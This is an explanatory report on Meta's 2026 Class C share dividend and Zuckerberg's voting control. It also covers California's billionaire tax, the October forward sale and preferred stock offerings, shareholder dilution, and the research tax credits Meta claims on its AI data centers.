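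If Zuckerberg sells or converts voting shares without also selling restricted Class C shares, he earns "Stapling Credits", which let him sell restricted shares later without giving up more votes at that time. The credits never expire. He can give Class A or Class C shares to charity, but the recipient must follow the agreement. If he or a related holder breaks the rule, a corresponding number of Class B shares convert into Class A shares, which removes the votes he should have given up. He has five trading days to correct an accidental breach. The restrictions end once the group holds no Class B shares.

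#### Price targets and the promise to stay

Meta may also pay further Class C dividends. Dina reports that shareholders will receive one each time the share price doubles from $580.60, provided that returns have averaged at least 10% a year. Before any adjustment for the January dividend, the first two targets would be $1,161.20 and $2,322.40. A price that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years and three months, so a slower rise would meet the return condition only if ordinary cash dividends made up the difference.

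All shareholders would receive these extra shares, so they would not transfer wealth from other investors to Zuckerberg. But they could help him keep more votes when he sells stock. The Stapling Condition becomes looser if his restricted Class C shares outnumber his voting shares and unused credits combined. For example, if he had 200 restricted Class C shares, 100 voting shares and no credits, he would have to give up only one voting share for every two Class C shares he sold. Meta calls the price targets "extraordinary", and they do require a large gain for all shareholders. But making it easier for a founder to sell is an odd way to keep his money invested in the company.

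In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company. The agreement makes an exception for "material unforeseen circumstances". According to Gioino, the committee considered it crucial for him to work near Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI group. Its members remembered the difficulties during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he could not work with his managers in person.

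### How much control the new shares protect

Zuckerberg's latest report to the SEC lists 341,117,213 shares, according to Phillips (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Collected Nearly $2 Billion in Dividends*. That is about 25.3 million more than the seven companies used for the consent. If nearly all of these are Class B shares, they carry about 3.41 billion of Meta's roughly 5.63 billion votes, which matches the commonly reported 60.6%.

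The October offerings will barely change that figure or the family companies' 56.1%. The common stock will add 40 million votes, and the preferred stock will add about 20 million more if it converts into Class A shares at $625. Meta plans to raise the remaining $60 billion with non-voting Class C shares. Selling Class A shares at the same price would add another 96 million votes.

| | Total votes (billion) | Seven family companies | All of Zuckerberg's shares |
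|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offerings | 5.63 | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| After about 60 million new votes | 5.69 | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| If Meta also raised $60 billion with Class A shares at $625 | 5.79 | 54.6% | 59.0% |

Using non-voting shares for the $60 billion therefore saves Zuckerberg about one percentage point of the vote. It saves him somewhat more if Meta sells the shares after the January dividend, because Class A shares should then cost about half as much and the company would have to sell twice as many to raise the same amount. Selling Class A shares at $312.50 each would add 192 million votes, leaving the seven companies with 53.7% and Zuckerberg with about 58% in total, still a comfortable majority.

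The committee similarly found that Zuckerberg was "not on the verge of losing voting control". Citing Meta's filing, Gerut reports that the company could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost his majority. Based on the share counts, Meta would have to issue about 1.19 billion new Class A shares to reduce his share of the votes to 50%, which would raise $692 billion at $580.60 each. The $97.5 billion plan is about a seventh of that.

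The need for a non-voting class looks stronger over a longer period. Rijo argues in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (2026) that the company will need far more outside capital than it has announced. Stock-based pay would also reduce Zuckerberg's voting percentage. Meta recorded $21 billion of it in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate and a price of $625, the company would issue about 45 million shares a year, before subtracting any withheld for employees' taxes. That is more than the number of common shares it sold in October, but stock-based pay alone would take about 26 years to end his majority.

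Zuckerberg would lose control much faster by selling his own shares than if Meta issued new ones, because he gives up ten votes with each Class B share he sells. Under the old rules, and with no other changes, he could have sold about 108 million Class B shares before his voting power fell to 50%. That is just under a third of his holding, worth about $68 billion at $625 a share. Meta would have to issue roughly ten times that amount in new Class A shares to have the same effect. Zuckerberg has also pledged Meta stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, so he has a reason to keep selling even without a tax bill.

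If Zuckerberg sold half of his original holding under the old rules, his ownership would fall from about 13.4% to 6.7%, and his share of the votes would fall to about 42%. Under the agreement, if he waits until 2035 and sells only Class C shares, his ownership would fall to the same 6.7% but he would keep 60.6% of the votes, assuming that Meta issues no new voting shares. The new class therefore protects his control much more from his own selling than from the October share sale.

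### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 asked Californians to approve a one-time 5% tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including stakes in companies, according to Kaplow's *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (2026). It would have applied to people who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Unlike an income tax, it would have taxed what they owned even if they had sold nothing that year. Opponents said that it would drive wealthy people away. Gioino reports that by October, seven billionaires with about $540 billion in wealth had publicly moved out.

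Gioino put Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion. Zuckerberg would probably have had to sell more than $12 billion of stock to pay it, because the sale would be taxed. Founders usually paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all the proceeds count as a gain, and the top federal and California tax rates on such gains total about 37%. At that rate, he would have needed to sell about $19 billion of stock to keep $12 billion. He could have borrowed some of the money instead, but would have owed interest.

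The free Class C shares would have covered the sale. Twenty percent of Zuckerberg's 341 million new shares is about 68 million, worth about $21 billion at $312.50 each. That is close to the amount the tax might have required him to sell, which suggests that the tax strongly influenced the size of the allowance, although Meta has said that its reasons for creating the shares went well beyond his finances.

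Meta estimated that, without the new class, selling enough stock to pay the tax could have cut Zuckerberg's voting power to about 53%. But a $19 billion sale of Class B shares at $625 each would have reduced it from 60.6% to only about 58%. Meta may have counted only the 56.1% that belongs to the seven family companies, which the same sale would have reduced to about 53%. He would have kept his majority in both cases.

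Californians voted on 3 November, and news organizations reported about a week later that they had rejected the proposal. The campaign split traditional allies and broke the state's spending record for a tax measure, according to CBS News. Technology leaders helped fund the campaign against the proposal, according to AP's *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* (2026). CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one and that the health care workers' union behind the proposal plans to try again in 2028.

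The result does not cancel the agreement. In August the committee had offered new shares "if, and only if" the tax became law, but the final terms let Zuckerberg sell the first 20% for any reason, including to fund philanthropy or investments. The promise to stay near Meta's headquarters also remains. If voters approve another wealth tax in 2028, he will already have been free to sell stock for more than a year without losing votes.

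### Critics, the board's answer and the lawsuit

Critics objected to Meta's voting structure long before the company proposed Class C shares. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal listed by the investor network PRI, asked the board to give every share one vote and suggested phasing out the extra Class B rights within seven years. Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, supported equal voting rights at Meta's 2025 annual meeting to protect ordinary shareholders. The board opposed the idea. Glass Lewis also criticized Xu for failing to implement a shareholder proposal and recommended withholding votes from him. A year later, he helped negotiate with Zuckerberg.

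These critics want Zuckerberg's votes to match his ownership more closely, but the new class allows the gap to grow. A controlling shareholder who owns less of the company loses less money from a bad decision. If a $100 billion data center project turned out to be worthless, Zuckerberg's part of the loss would be $13.4 billion with 13.4% ownership and $6.7 billion with 6.7%. In both cases he would have the same power to approve the project, and other shareholders could not replace the directors over his objection.

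The board replies, as it argued in 2016, that other shareholders also benefit from keeping a founder who can plan for the long term. It says the Stapling Condition discourages Zuckerberg from selling quickly and the quarterly releases give him a reason to stay. It also said that under the tax he "would effectively be paying to serve" as chief executive, because he takes almost no salary.

The last point is the weakest. Zuckerberg would have owed the tax because of where he lived on 1 January 2026, whether he stayed in his job or resigned. His salary is $1, but Phillips calculates that his shares pay about $716 million a year in dividends, which he would also receive if he resigned. The stronger argument for the board is that the committee rejected the 20-for-one request, avoided a separate pay package and won restrictions on most of the shares, though this is less impressive if his first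 request was never realistic.

Noah (2026) had opposed the tax, but in *The California Billionaire Tax Just Scored Mark Zuckerberg a Raise* he argued that Zuckerberg had gamed the system and come out ahead. The word "raise" is loose, since every shareholder gets the same dividend per share. Only Zuckerberg gains the chance to turn part of a controlling stake into cash while keeping control.

On 27 October two pension and benefit funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes. They want to represent all Class A shareholders and stop the plan before it takes effect. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and the directors of approving unfair terms. They also claim that he could sell billions of dollars of stock while cementing his control,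 according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. According to Dina, the plaintiffs estimate that he could sell about $23.8 billion at once. Their figure is higher than the $21 billion above, probably because they used an earlier, higher share price.

The plaintiffs say that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new voting shares that Meta might need to fund its plans. They call the first threat empty because the tax applied to people who lived in California in January, so moving in September would not have spared him. That weakens his stated reason for leaving but does not prove that he would have stayed, since he could have moved to avoid later taxes. The committee was also worried about his absence, whatever the reason for it. The threat to block new shares is potentially more serious, because he had enough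 votes to make it difficult for Meta to change its charter without him. These remain allegations, although the plaintiffs took much of their account of the talks from Meta's own filing.

The committee's independence is likely to be central to the case. Under a 2025 change to Delaware law, approval by a properly informed committee of disinterested directors can protect many deals with a controlling shareholder from this kind of lawsuit. The plaintiffs argue that the three members were not independent enough. They mention that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. His donation suggests that he shared Zuckerberg's view of Proposition 40, but not necessarily that he would accept terms that were bad for Meta. His friendship with Zuckerberg is more directly relevant.

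If the plaintiffs win an order before 19 January, Meta will have no Class C shares to sell in the proposed $60 billion programme. It could sell Class A shares instead, which would slightly reduce Zuckerberg's voting power.

Meta must also send shareholders a definitive information statement, a routine step that SEC rules require at least 20 days before the change takes effect. For a 19 January start, the deadline is 30 December. The notice Meta filed in October was the preliminary version. Earnings Feed's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a list of the company's filings, shows no definitive statement between 2 and 23 November.

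## The three-part share sale, 26 to 29 October 2026

On Monday 26 October, Meta launched the sale of $22.5 billion of Class A shares and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend and later turns into common stock. It also said it might sell up to $60 billion of Class C shares from 2027. The three amounts add up to $95 billion, the figure in the first headlines. Meta began raising money almost three months before the Class C shares were due to exist because the other two parts of the plan use different kinds of stock.

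Meta had raised that total by $2.5 billion when it published the prices at about 10 p.m. in California, some 16 hours after Hoffman reported the launch. It was already 27 October in Europe and Asia, so many outlets give that date. Meta had enlarged the Class A sale to $25 billion and left the other two amounts unchanged. At $625 a share, this meant selling 40 million Class A shares instead of 36 million.

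| $ billion | At launch | At pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| October offerings | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Possible Class C sales from 2027 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Whole plan | 95.0 | 97.5 |

A company selling this many shares at once normally has to accept less than the market price. 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026), which rounds the plan up to $98 billion, puts the discount at 2.7% from the previous Friday's close. That implies a close of about $642, so Meta gave up roughly $17 a share, or $700 million in total, relative to that price. It could hardly have sold 40 million shares at $642, though, because news of a large offering usually pushes the price down.

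Meta also planned to give the banks selling the preferred stock a 30-day option to buy another 37.5 million depositary shares, the $50 fractions in which it sold that stock. This would raise up to $1.875 billion more. The banks could use the option only for over-allotments, which are sales beyond the planned size of an offering. Banks often sell about 15% more shares than they have agreed to buy from the company. If the price then rises, they use the option to buy the extra shares at the offering price. If it falls, they buy them for less in the market, which also supports the price.

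If the banks used the whole option, the October offerings would rise to $39.375 billion and the plan to $99.375 billion. Their 30 days to use it ended around 25 November. The $97.5 billion total dates from the night of the pricing and excludes the option, so it doesn't show whether the banks used it.

The three parts bring in cash and create new common shares at very different times:

| | When Meta receives the cash | When new common shares appear |
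|---|---|---|
| $25 billion of Class A shares | By 19 November 2027 | When Meta receives the cash |
| $12.5 billion of preferred stock | When the offering closes | At conversion, probably in 2029 |
| Up to $60 billion of Class C shares | As Meta sells them, from early 2027 at the soonest | As Meta sells them |

### Selling borrowed shares

Meta signed forward sale agreements with Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs & Co. instead of issuing new shares and receiving the money within days, as a company does in an ordinary offering. According to EconoTimes, those banks or their affiliates could borrow the 40 million shares from third parties. The lenders in such deals are typically index funds, pension funds and other long-term holders, who earn a fee. The banks then passed the shares to the underwriters, which sell the offering to investors, at a closing Meta expected on 29 October.

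The investors who paid $625 own ordinary Class A shares, and they keep them whatever Meta does next. The banks hold the money and owe 40 million shares to the lenders. When Meta issues new shares to the banks, the banks pay Meta and use those shares to settle what they owe the lenders. Until then, Meta has as many shares as before the sale.

This arrangement leaves the banks with little exposure to Meta's share price, because they have already sold at a fixed price and agreed to buy at nearly the same price. They would lose little if the shares fell in 2027 and gain nothing if they rose.

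Meta expects to receive $24.9 billion before expenses, or roughly $622.50 a share. That is about $2.50 less than the offering price, and the difference is probably the underwriters' fee.

#### How the forward price moves

The price that Meta will eventually receive is not quite fixed. In agreements of this kind, it usually grows each day by a short-term interest rate minus a spread, which is a small margin for the banks, and falls by a set amount around each dividend date:

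forward price = initial price × (1 + (interest rate − spread) × years elapsed) − dividends

The interest compensates the company for leaving its money with the banks. The dividends are subtracted because the banks must pay the share lenders any dividends missed while their shares are on loan.

If the interest rate minus the spread is 3% and Meta waits the full 386 days from 29 October 2026 to 19 November 2027, interest would add about $19.75 to the initial $622.50. Four quarterly dividends at the 2026 rate of $0.525 would subtract $2.10. Meta would then receive about $640 a share, or $25.6 billion.

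Waiting for the extra $700 million would leave Meta little better off, because it could have taken $24.9 billion in October and earned a similar amount in safe short-term securities. If short-term rates fell below the spread, the forward price would gradually fall instead of rising.

#### Three ways to settle

Meta plans to issue and deliver the shares on one or more dates of its choice. This method, called physical settlement, is the only one that would bring in the full amount. Forward sale agreements usually also let a company settle in cash or in a smaller number of shares (net share settlement). In either case, the two sides exchange only the difference between the forward price and the market price, and the banks buy shares in the market to return to the lenders.

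With a forward price of $640, and ignoring the effect of the banks' own buying, the results would be:

| Share price at settlement | Physical settlement | Cash settlement | Net share settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Meta delivers 40 million shares for $25.6 billion | Banks pay Meta $5.6 billion | Banks give Meta 11.2 million shares |
| $800 | Meta delivers 40 million shares for $25.6 billion | Meta pays banks $6.4 billion | Meta gives banks 8 million shares |

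If Meta's shares fell to $500, cash settlement would bring it $5.6 billion without dilution, which might appeal to Meta if it no longer needed the money. But Meta would give up $20 billion of funding just when its lower share price had made new equity more expensive. At $800, cash settlement would cost Meta $6.4 billion and raise nothing. Physical settlement is therefore by far the most likely outcome unless Meta cuts its spending plans.

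#### Why agree to wait?

A forward sale lets a company lock in the current share price and collect the money later. That suited Meta, which had plenty of cash in October 2026 but large bills due in 2027. It could sell while investors were willing to buy, without taking in the cash before it was needed.

Waiting also delays dilution. If Meta had issued 40 million shares in October, they would have counted immediately in its earnings per share, the profit figure that investors watch most closely. Under American accounting rules, a forward sale has a much smaller effect before settlement, because the company counts only the shares it would issue minus those it could buy back with the proceeds at the average market price.

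At an average price of $700, for example, $24.9 billion would buy about 35.6 million shares. Only the remaining 4.4 million would count in diluted earnings per share, which includes shares a company may have to issue. If the average price stayed below the forward price, none would count. This method makes the early figures look better but doesn't change the eventual number of shares, so a valuation of Meta in 2028 should include all 40 million.

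The saving on dividends is small. Dividends on 40 million shares would total $84 million a year at the 2026 rate, and the forward price falls to reflect them anyway.

Meta gives up the gain from any rise in its share price before settlement. If the shares reached $900, it would still receive about $640 each for the 40 million shares, $10.4 billion less than they would then be worth. An immediate sale at $625 would have had the same drawback. A disadvantage specific to forwards is that banks can usually demand early settlement in certain circumstances, such as when they can no longer borrow the shares at a reasonable cost. Meta would then have to issue shares sooner than it wanted, although it would also get its money sooner.

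### Preferred stock that has to convert

The preferred stock brings in cash right away and puts off the new common shares for longer. Each $50 depositary share is a one-twentieth interest in a $1,000 preferred share, and the smaller unit is easier for investors to trade. Meta sold 250 million depositary shares, which represent 12.5 million preferred shares.

Preferred stock ranks ahead of common stock, and a company normally has to pay its preferred dividends before it can pay any to common shareholders. The mandatory conversion matters more here, because Meta's preferred stock will become common stock even if the share price has collapsed. The owner of an ordinary convertible bond can choose to convert it into shares if the price rises, or wait for repayment in cash if it does not.

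At launch, Meta left the dividend and conversion terms open until pricing, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Mandatory convertibles usually convert after about three years, which here would be autumn 2029. They usually have two reference prices. The initial price is typically what investors paid for common stock in a same-day offering, and the threshold price is often 20% to 30% higher.

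Let I be the initial price, T the threshold price, and P the average price of the common stock shortly before conversion. Each $1,000 preferred share then becomes:

- 1,000 ÷ I common shares if P is at or below I
- 1,000 ÷ P common shares if P is between I and T
- 1,000 ÷ T common shares if P is at or above T

If the initial price were $625 and the threshold were 25% higher, at $781.25, each preferred share would convert into at most 1.6 common shares (1,000 ÷ 625) and at least 1.28 (1,000 ÷ 781.25). The table compares a preferred share with $1,000 of Class A shares bought at $625, before any dividends.

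| Share price at conversion | Common shares per preferred share | Their value | Value of $1,000 of Class A shares | New shares in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.60 | $800 | $800 | 20.0 million |
| $700 | 1.43 | $1,000 | $1,120 | 17.9 million |
| $900 | 1.28 | $1,152 | $1,440 | 16.0 million |

The holder bears the full loss if the shares fall, gains nothing from the first 25% of a rise and gets 80% of any rise beyond that, but collects a larger dividend in exchange. Class A shares bought for $1,000 pay only about $3.36 a year, or 0.34%, so the preferred dividend does not have to be very high to be attractive.

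Each percentage point of that dividend costs Meta $125 million a year. For comparison, Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026 at interest rates from 4.55% for those due in 2031 to 6.45% for those due in 2066, according to BamSEC's list of its underwriting agreements. Meta's borrowing costs had risen since its previous bond sale, from 4.875% to 5.25% on ten-year bonds and from 5.5% to 6.2% on 20-year bonds.

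A company can deduct bond interest from its taxable profit but generally cannot deduct preferred dividends. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the 4.55% bond costs Meta about 3.6% after tax. The preferred stock is therefore likely to cost more each year until it converts. But Meta will never have to repay the $12.5 billion it raised from the preferred stock, while the bond is due in 2031. Credit rating agencies often treat mandatory convertibles largely as equity for this reason, which helps a company that expects to borrow again.

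The structure also reduces dilution if Meta's investments succeed. In the illustration, Meta issues 20 million shares if the price stays at or below $625, but only 16 million if it rises above $781.25. The 4 million shares it avoids issuing would be worth at least $3.1 billion. In exchange, common shareholders bear the cost of three years of preferred dividends.

金融界 notes that the preferred stock delays part of the dilution. Meta will have to issue at least the minimum number of shares whatever the share price, and the only unknown is how many more it will issue.

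### Selling $60 billion a little at a time

The Class C sales, of up to $60 billion, make up more than 60% of the plan and are the part most likely to change. In October Meta had not signed an agreement or settled the size, timing or terms, and it warned that it might not start the programme or raise the full amount, according to EconoTimes. No bank or investor has promised to provide the money.

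Meta has in mind an at-the-market programme, in which a company sells new shares gradually at the current market price. The company first signs an agreement with one or more banks and files a prospectus supplement stating the maximum amount it may sell. On any trading day, it can then tell a bank how many shares to sell and the lowest price to accept. The bank sells them in ordinary trades, and the buyers usually don't know that their shares came from the company. The company receives the money about a day later, minus a small commission. It can stop selling at any time, and it normally reports the total sold once a quarter.

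Selling small amounts through a bank avoids the discount that Meta had to offer in October to persuade dozens of funds to take several billion dollars of stock overnight. But Meta would have no guaranteed price for the Class C shares, whereas it knows almost exactly what the 40 million shares in the forward sale will bring in. If the market slumped in 2027, Meta would have to sell more Class C shares, accept less money or wait.

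Selling $60 billion over a year of about 250 trading days would still mean selling $240 million a day, or 768,000 Class C shares at $312.50. For the banks to stay below 10% of each day's trading, investors would have to trade at least $2.4 billion of Class C shares a day. Companies tend to stop selling shortly before they publish results and whenever they have important news that investors haven't heard. If Meta could sell on only 150 days of the year, it would have to sell $400 million a day, so it may well need more than a year.

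It cannot start until investors can trade Class C shares, which Meta must hand out by 26 January 2027. Meta's board chooses the record date, the day an investor must own the old shares to receive the new ones. Meta also usually reports its fourth-quarter results in late January, so February is probably the earliest practical month for sales. The lawsuit in Delaware could delay them further.

The programme could widen any discount on Class C shares, because anyone who buys them in February will know that Meta may be selling more for months. At a 5% discount to $312.50, Meta would need to sell about 202 million shares to raise $60 billion, instead of 192 million. The extra 10 million shares would dilute all shareholders, including Zuckerberg.

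### What the January dividend does to the October deals

In theory, the Class C dividend causes a problem for the two October offerings. Meta agreed to deliver 40 million Class A shares at about $622.50 each, but nobody would pay that much after the dividend has roughly halved the price of a Class A share.

Contracts for forward sales and convertibles normally include rules meant to leave both sides as well off after an event like the Class C dividend as they were before it. If Meta delivers the forward shares before the record date, no adjustment is necessary, because the new shares will receive the dividend like any others.

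If Meta delivers the shares later, it could provide one Class A and one Class C share together for the original price. That would suit the banks, because they owe the lenders the Class C shares the lenders would have received if they had kept their stock. The other common method is to halve the price and double the number of Class A shares. Meta would receive about $24.9 billion either way, before interest and ordinary dividends.

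The preferred stock can work in the same two ways. In the earlier illustration, a holder might receive up to 1.6 Class A and 1.6 Class C shares, or up to 3.2 Class A shares. If the two classes trade at different prices, a common formula corrects for the difference:

new conversion rate = old rate × old share price ÷ (old share price − value of one Class C share)

If a $625 share became a Class A share worth $320 and a Class C share worth $305, the maximum rate would rise from 1.6 to 3.125 Class A shares (1.6 × 625 ÷ 320). Those shares would be worth $1,000, the same as 1.6 old shares at $625.

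The delivery method does not change the amount raised, but it slightly affects the votes. Across both offerings, delivering the two classes together would add about 60 million votes. Delivering only Class A shares would add about 120 million, which would lower Zuckerberg's share of the votes by about another 0.6 percentage points, to a little over 59%.

### How much smaller each shareholder's slice becomes

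In *Meta's Unusual Stock Split Comes With a $60 Billion Twist*, Duprey (2026) describes the Class C dividend as a split that also helps Meta raise capital, and asks how the plan will affect investors' share of future earnings. The dividend doubles every holder's shares, so only the shares Meta sells will dilute existing holders.

Counting in old shares keeps the two apart. One share before January equals one Class A share plus one Class C share after it. Meta had 2.538 billion shares in April 2026. On 8 June, BamSEC listed a market value of $1.486 trillion and a share price of $585.39, which imply the same number. The total has probably grown a little since, because Meta pays its employees partly in stock, but another 20 million shares would change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

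The forward sale adds 40 million shares regardless of the share price. How many shares the other two parts add depends on Meta's stock price when the company sells the Class C shares and when the preferred stock converts. The estimates below use the same price for both, ignore fees and keep the illustrative threshold of $781.25.

| Value of one old share | Forward sale | Preferred stock | Class C sales | Total new shares | Increase in share count | Fall in an existing holder's percentage |
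|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 40 million | 20 million | 120 million | 180 million | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| $625 | 40 million | 20 million | 96 million | 156 million | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| $800 | 40 million | 16 million | 75 million | 131 million | 5.2% | 4.9% |

The last column shows the relative fall in an existing shareholder's stake. At $625 a share, someone who owned 1% of Meta before the plan would own about 0.94% after it. The October offerings alone would reduce that 1% to about 0.98%, so most of the dilution would come from sales that Meta has not yet agreed to make.

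At a share price of $625, total profit would have to rise by about 6.1% to keep profit per share the same. It would also have to cover the preferred dividends until the preferred shares convert.

Stock-based pay also dilutes shareholders, though more slowly. Meta's share count grew by about 26 million between July 2025, when it was 2.512 billion, and April 2026, even after some buybacks. The October offerings therefore differ less from the recent past than their size suggests.

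### Is it a record?

Asharq Al-Awsat used the word "record" in its headline, but its article says only that this is Meta's "largest-ever equity fundraising". The $12.5 billion of preferred stock alone would make that true. Facebook's stock market debut in 2012 raised about $16 billion, but more than half went to existing shareholders who were selling, and the company itself received about $6.8 billion.

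Whether Meta's plan is a record for any company depends on whether one counts the full $97.5 billion or only the $37.5 billion that Meta priced. The full amount is larger than Alphabet's $84.75 billion of offerings in June 2026 and the roughly $70 billion share sale in 2010 by Petrobras, the Brazilian state-controlled oil company, in which the government paid for much of its stock with rights to oil. The amount priced is less than half of Alphabet's total and a little over half of Petrobras's.

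金融界 says more cautiously that the plan would rank among the largest in history if Meta completes it. That seems right, because calling it the largest share sale ever would mean counting $60 billion of shares that Meta had not yet issued and might never sell.

### What the money is for

Meta publicly tied the sale closely to AI. When the sale launched, Meta said it was building four data center "superclusters", each with more than a gigawatt of capacity, and expected its total infrastructure capacity to nearly double in 2026, according to EconoTimes. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta also said that its AI spending supports its apps, AI agents for people and businesses, products for companies and AI glasses.

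Meta has still formally committed only to using the money for "general corporate purposes". It could use the preferred stock proceeds to repay bonds, buy another company or pay for its legal settlements without breaking that commitment. 东方财富网's *Meta普通股发行规模上调至250亿美元，此前为225亿美元* (2026) puts those proceeds at about $12.5 billion after costs.

The promise is this loose because money from a share sale goes into the same accounts as money from advertising, so a promise to spend particular dollars on data centers would mean little. If Meta spent all $12.5 billion on servers and paid a legal bill from its advertising revenue, the result would be the same as the reverse.

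Meta's spending is better evidence of where the money will go than either description. At the third-quarter rate of capital expenditure, $12.5 billion would cover about 33 days, and the full $97.5 billion a little over eight months. Meta would have to cut its construction plans drastically to have much of the new money left for anything else.

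## The warning in the filings about taxes and regulation of AI

Meta warns investors about both regulation and taxes in its filings, but the tax warning is much more specific. In the list of risks with its second-quarter results, Meta mentioned "privacy, legislative, and regulatory concerns or developments", and its April results used similarly general wording. Such wording could cover a tax on data centers, a safety law for AI models or a privacy rule that has nothing to do with AI, so readers can't tell from it which rules Meta thinks are likely.

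Meta keeps a reserve for tax positions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, could challenge, and it lists uncertainty over its research tax credits as the first factor. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) takes this from a New York Times investigation. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also each report research credits of more than $1 billion a year, but the newspaper found that none of them had flagged the credit as a risk.

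The reserve is better evidence than a risk factor, because accounting rules require a company to estimate probabilities before it sets the amount. The company must assume that the IRS will examine the claim with full knowledge of the facts. If the claim would probably be upheld, the company records the largest benefit it has a better than even chance of keeping. Suppose it claims $100 million and estimates a 30% chance of keeping all of it, a 30% chance of keeping $60 million and a 40% chance of keeping $20 million. It has a 60% chance of keeping at least $60 million, so it records $60 million and reserves the other $40 million.

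Meta's reserve rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years. The $5.8 billion increase is close to the $5.9 billion of research credits Meta used in 2024 and 2025, but Meta doesn't necessarily expect to lose all of those credits, because the reserve also covers other uncertain tax positions. Large multinationals often dispute how much of their profit belongs in each country.

Meta's $18.74 billion tax reserve is an accounting entry, not cash set aside for the IRS. If Meta lost on every tax position, it would have to pay that amount in cash, about half of the $37.5 billion it priced in October. Its reported profit would fall by much less because it has already counted most of the cost.

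### Can a working data center be an experiment?

Congress created the research credit in 1981 to encourage companies to do more research. A $1 credit reduces a company's tax bill by $1, while a $1 deduction reduces its taxable profit by $1, which saves 21 cents at the federal rate of 21%.

Many large companies calculate the credit with a simplified formula:

credit = 14% × (this year's qualifying spending − half the average of the previous three years)

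A company that raised its annual spending on qualifying research from $4 billion to $10 billion would get a credit of $1.12 billion, which is 14% of $8 billion. If it kept spending $10 billion a year, the credit would fall to $700 million by the fourth year. The formula favors fast growth in spending, and few companies have increased their spending as fast as Meta.

Qualifying spending includes researchers' pay and supplies but normally excludes equipment that a company depreciates, such as servers. However, the parts for a "pilot model", a version of a product that a company builds to settle doubts about the design, can count as research costs. Dina reports that Meta classifies its AI data centers as pilot models and claims the credit on chips it buys from Nvidia and other suppliers. Two people told the New York Times that Meta labels chips for AI data centers differently from chips for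 its standard data centers. Another said that some of Meta's finance staff had doubted whether the IRS would accept the approach.

The credit cut Meta's taxes by $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. Under the simplified formula, the $3.2 billion increase from 2023 to 2025 would require at least $23 billion more qualifying spending above the base. That is almost a third of Meta's capex in 2025, so researchers' pay alone seems unlikely to explain it.

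*Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* (Collins, 2026) probably overstates how much the data centers saved Meta in tax. The three-year total of $6.6 billion includes credits for Meta's ordinary research, and the company began claiming the credit for data centers only about two years ago. If ordinary research earned $700 million in credits every year, the data centers would account for about $4.5 billion.

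Meta argues that the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). This is plausible for part of the work. Engineers who connect hundreds of thousands of chips have to solve cooling, networking and power problems that smaller sites never had, and they can't be sure that a design will work. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, added that the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and used incentives that Congress had established decades ago. Meta declined to tell the New York Times what made the data centers experimental.

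Meta also uses these buildings to run its business, which is a problem because the credit doesn't cover standard operations. Zuckerberg has told investors that AI investments are accelerating every major part of the business. Past court cases are also discouraging. The chemical company Union Carbide lost an appeal in 2012 over raw materials it had used in experiments on its production lines, because it would have bought them anyway to make goods for sale. In 2023, a shipbuilder that had treated new vessels as pilot models lost because it could not show that enough of the work was experimentation.

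Meta would almost certainly have bought most of its chips whether or not its engineers learned anything from installing them. Its claim would therefore be stronger for a new cooling system or the first cluster of a new design than for every processor in a finished campus. But courts decide these cases on detailed records, and outsiders haven't seen Meta's. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the approach and has since pitched it to other companies, so a ruling against Meta could affect other companies too.

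Seven Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon, wrote to Zuckerberg about the credit on 13 October. They said subsidizing Meta's data centers was "not close to meeting this standard" of supporting innovation and research. They asked how much of each year's credit came from microchips, computing equipment and other data center materials, and requested an answer by 31 October. Meta launched and priced its share sale between the letter and that deadline.

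A letter from senators can't remove the credit, but the IRS could disallow past claims and charge interest, or Congress could narrow the credit for future years. A narrower credit would raise Meta's income tax, which would reduce operating cash flow and therefore free cash flow, even though income tax isn't part of capex or operating expense.

### Why the tax rate was 2%, 24% and 87%

A company's effective tax rate is the income tax in its accounts divided by its profit before tax. Meta's was 2% for the first nine months of 2026, when it recorded $1.03 billion of tax on $53.5 billion of profit. Most of the difference from a normal rate comes from an $8.03 billion benefit that is separate from the research credit.

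In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which let companies deduct the cost of equipment and domestic research sooner. Meta's ordinary tax bill fell so far that the company expected to owe the corporate alternative minimum tax, a 15% tax on a version of the profit that large companies report to shareholders. Meta therefore no longer expected to use some of the future tax savings on its balance sheet. It wrote them down by $15.93 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which raised its tax rate for that quarter to 87%. The write-down used no cash that quarter.

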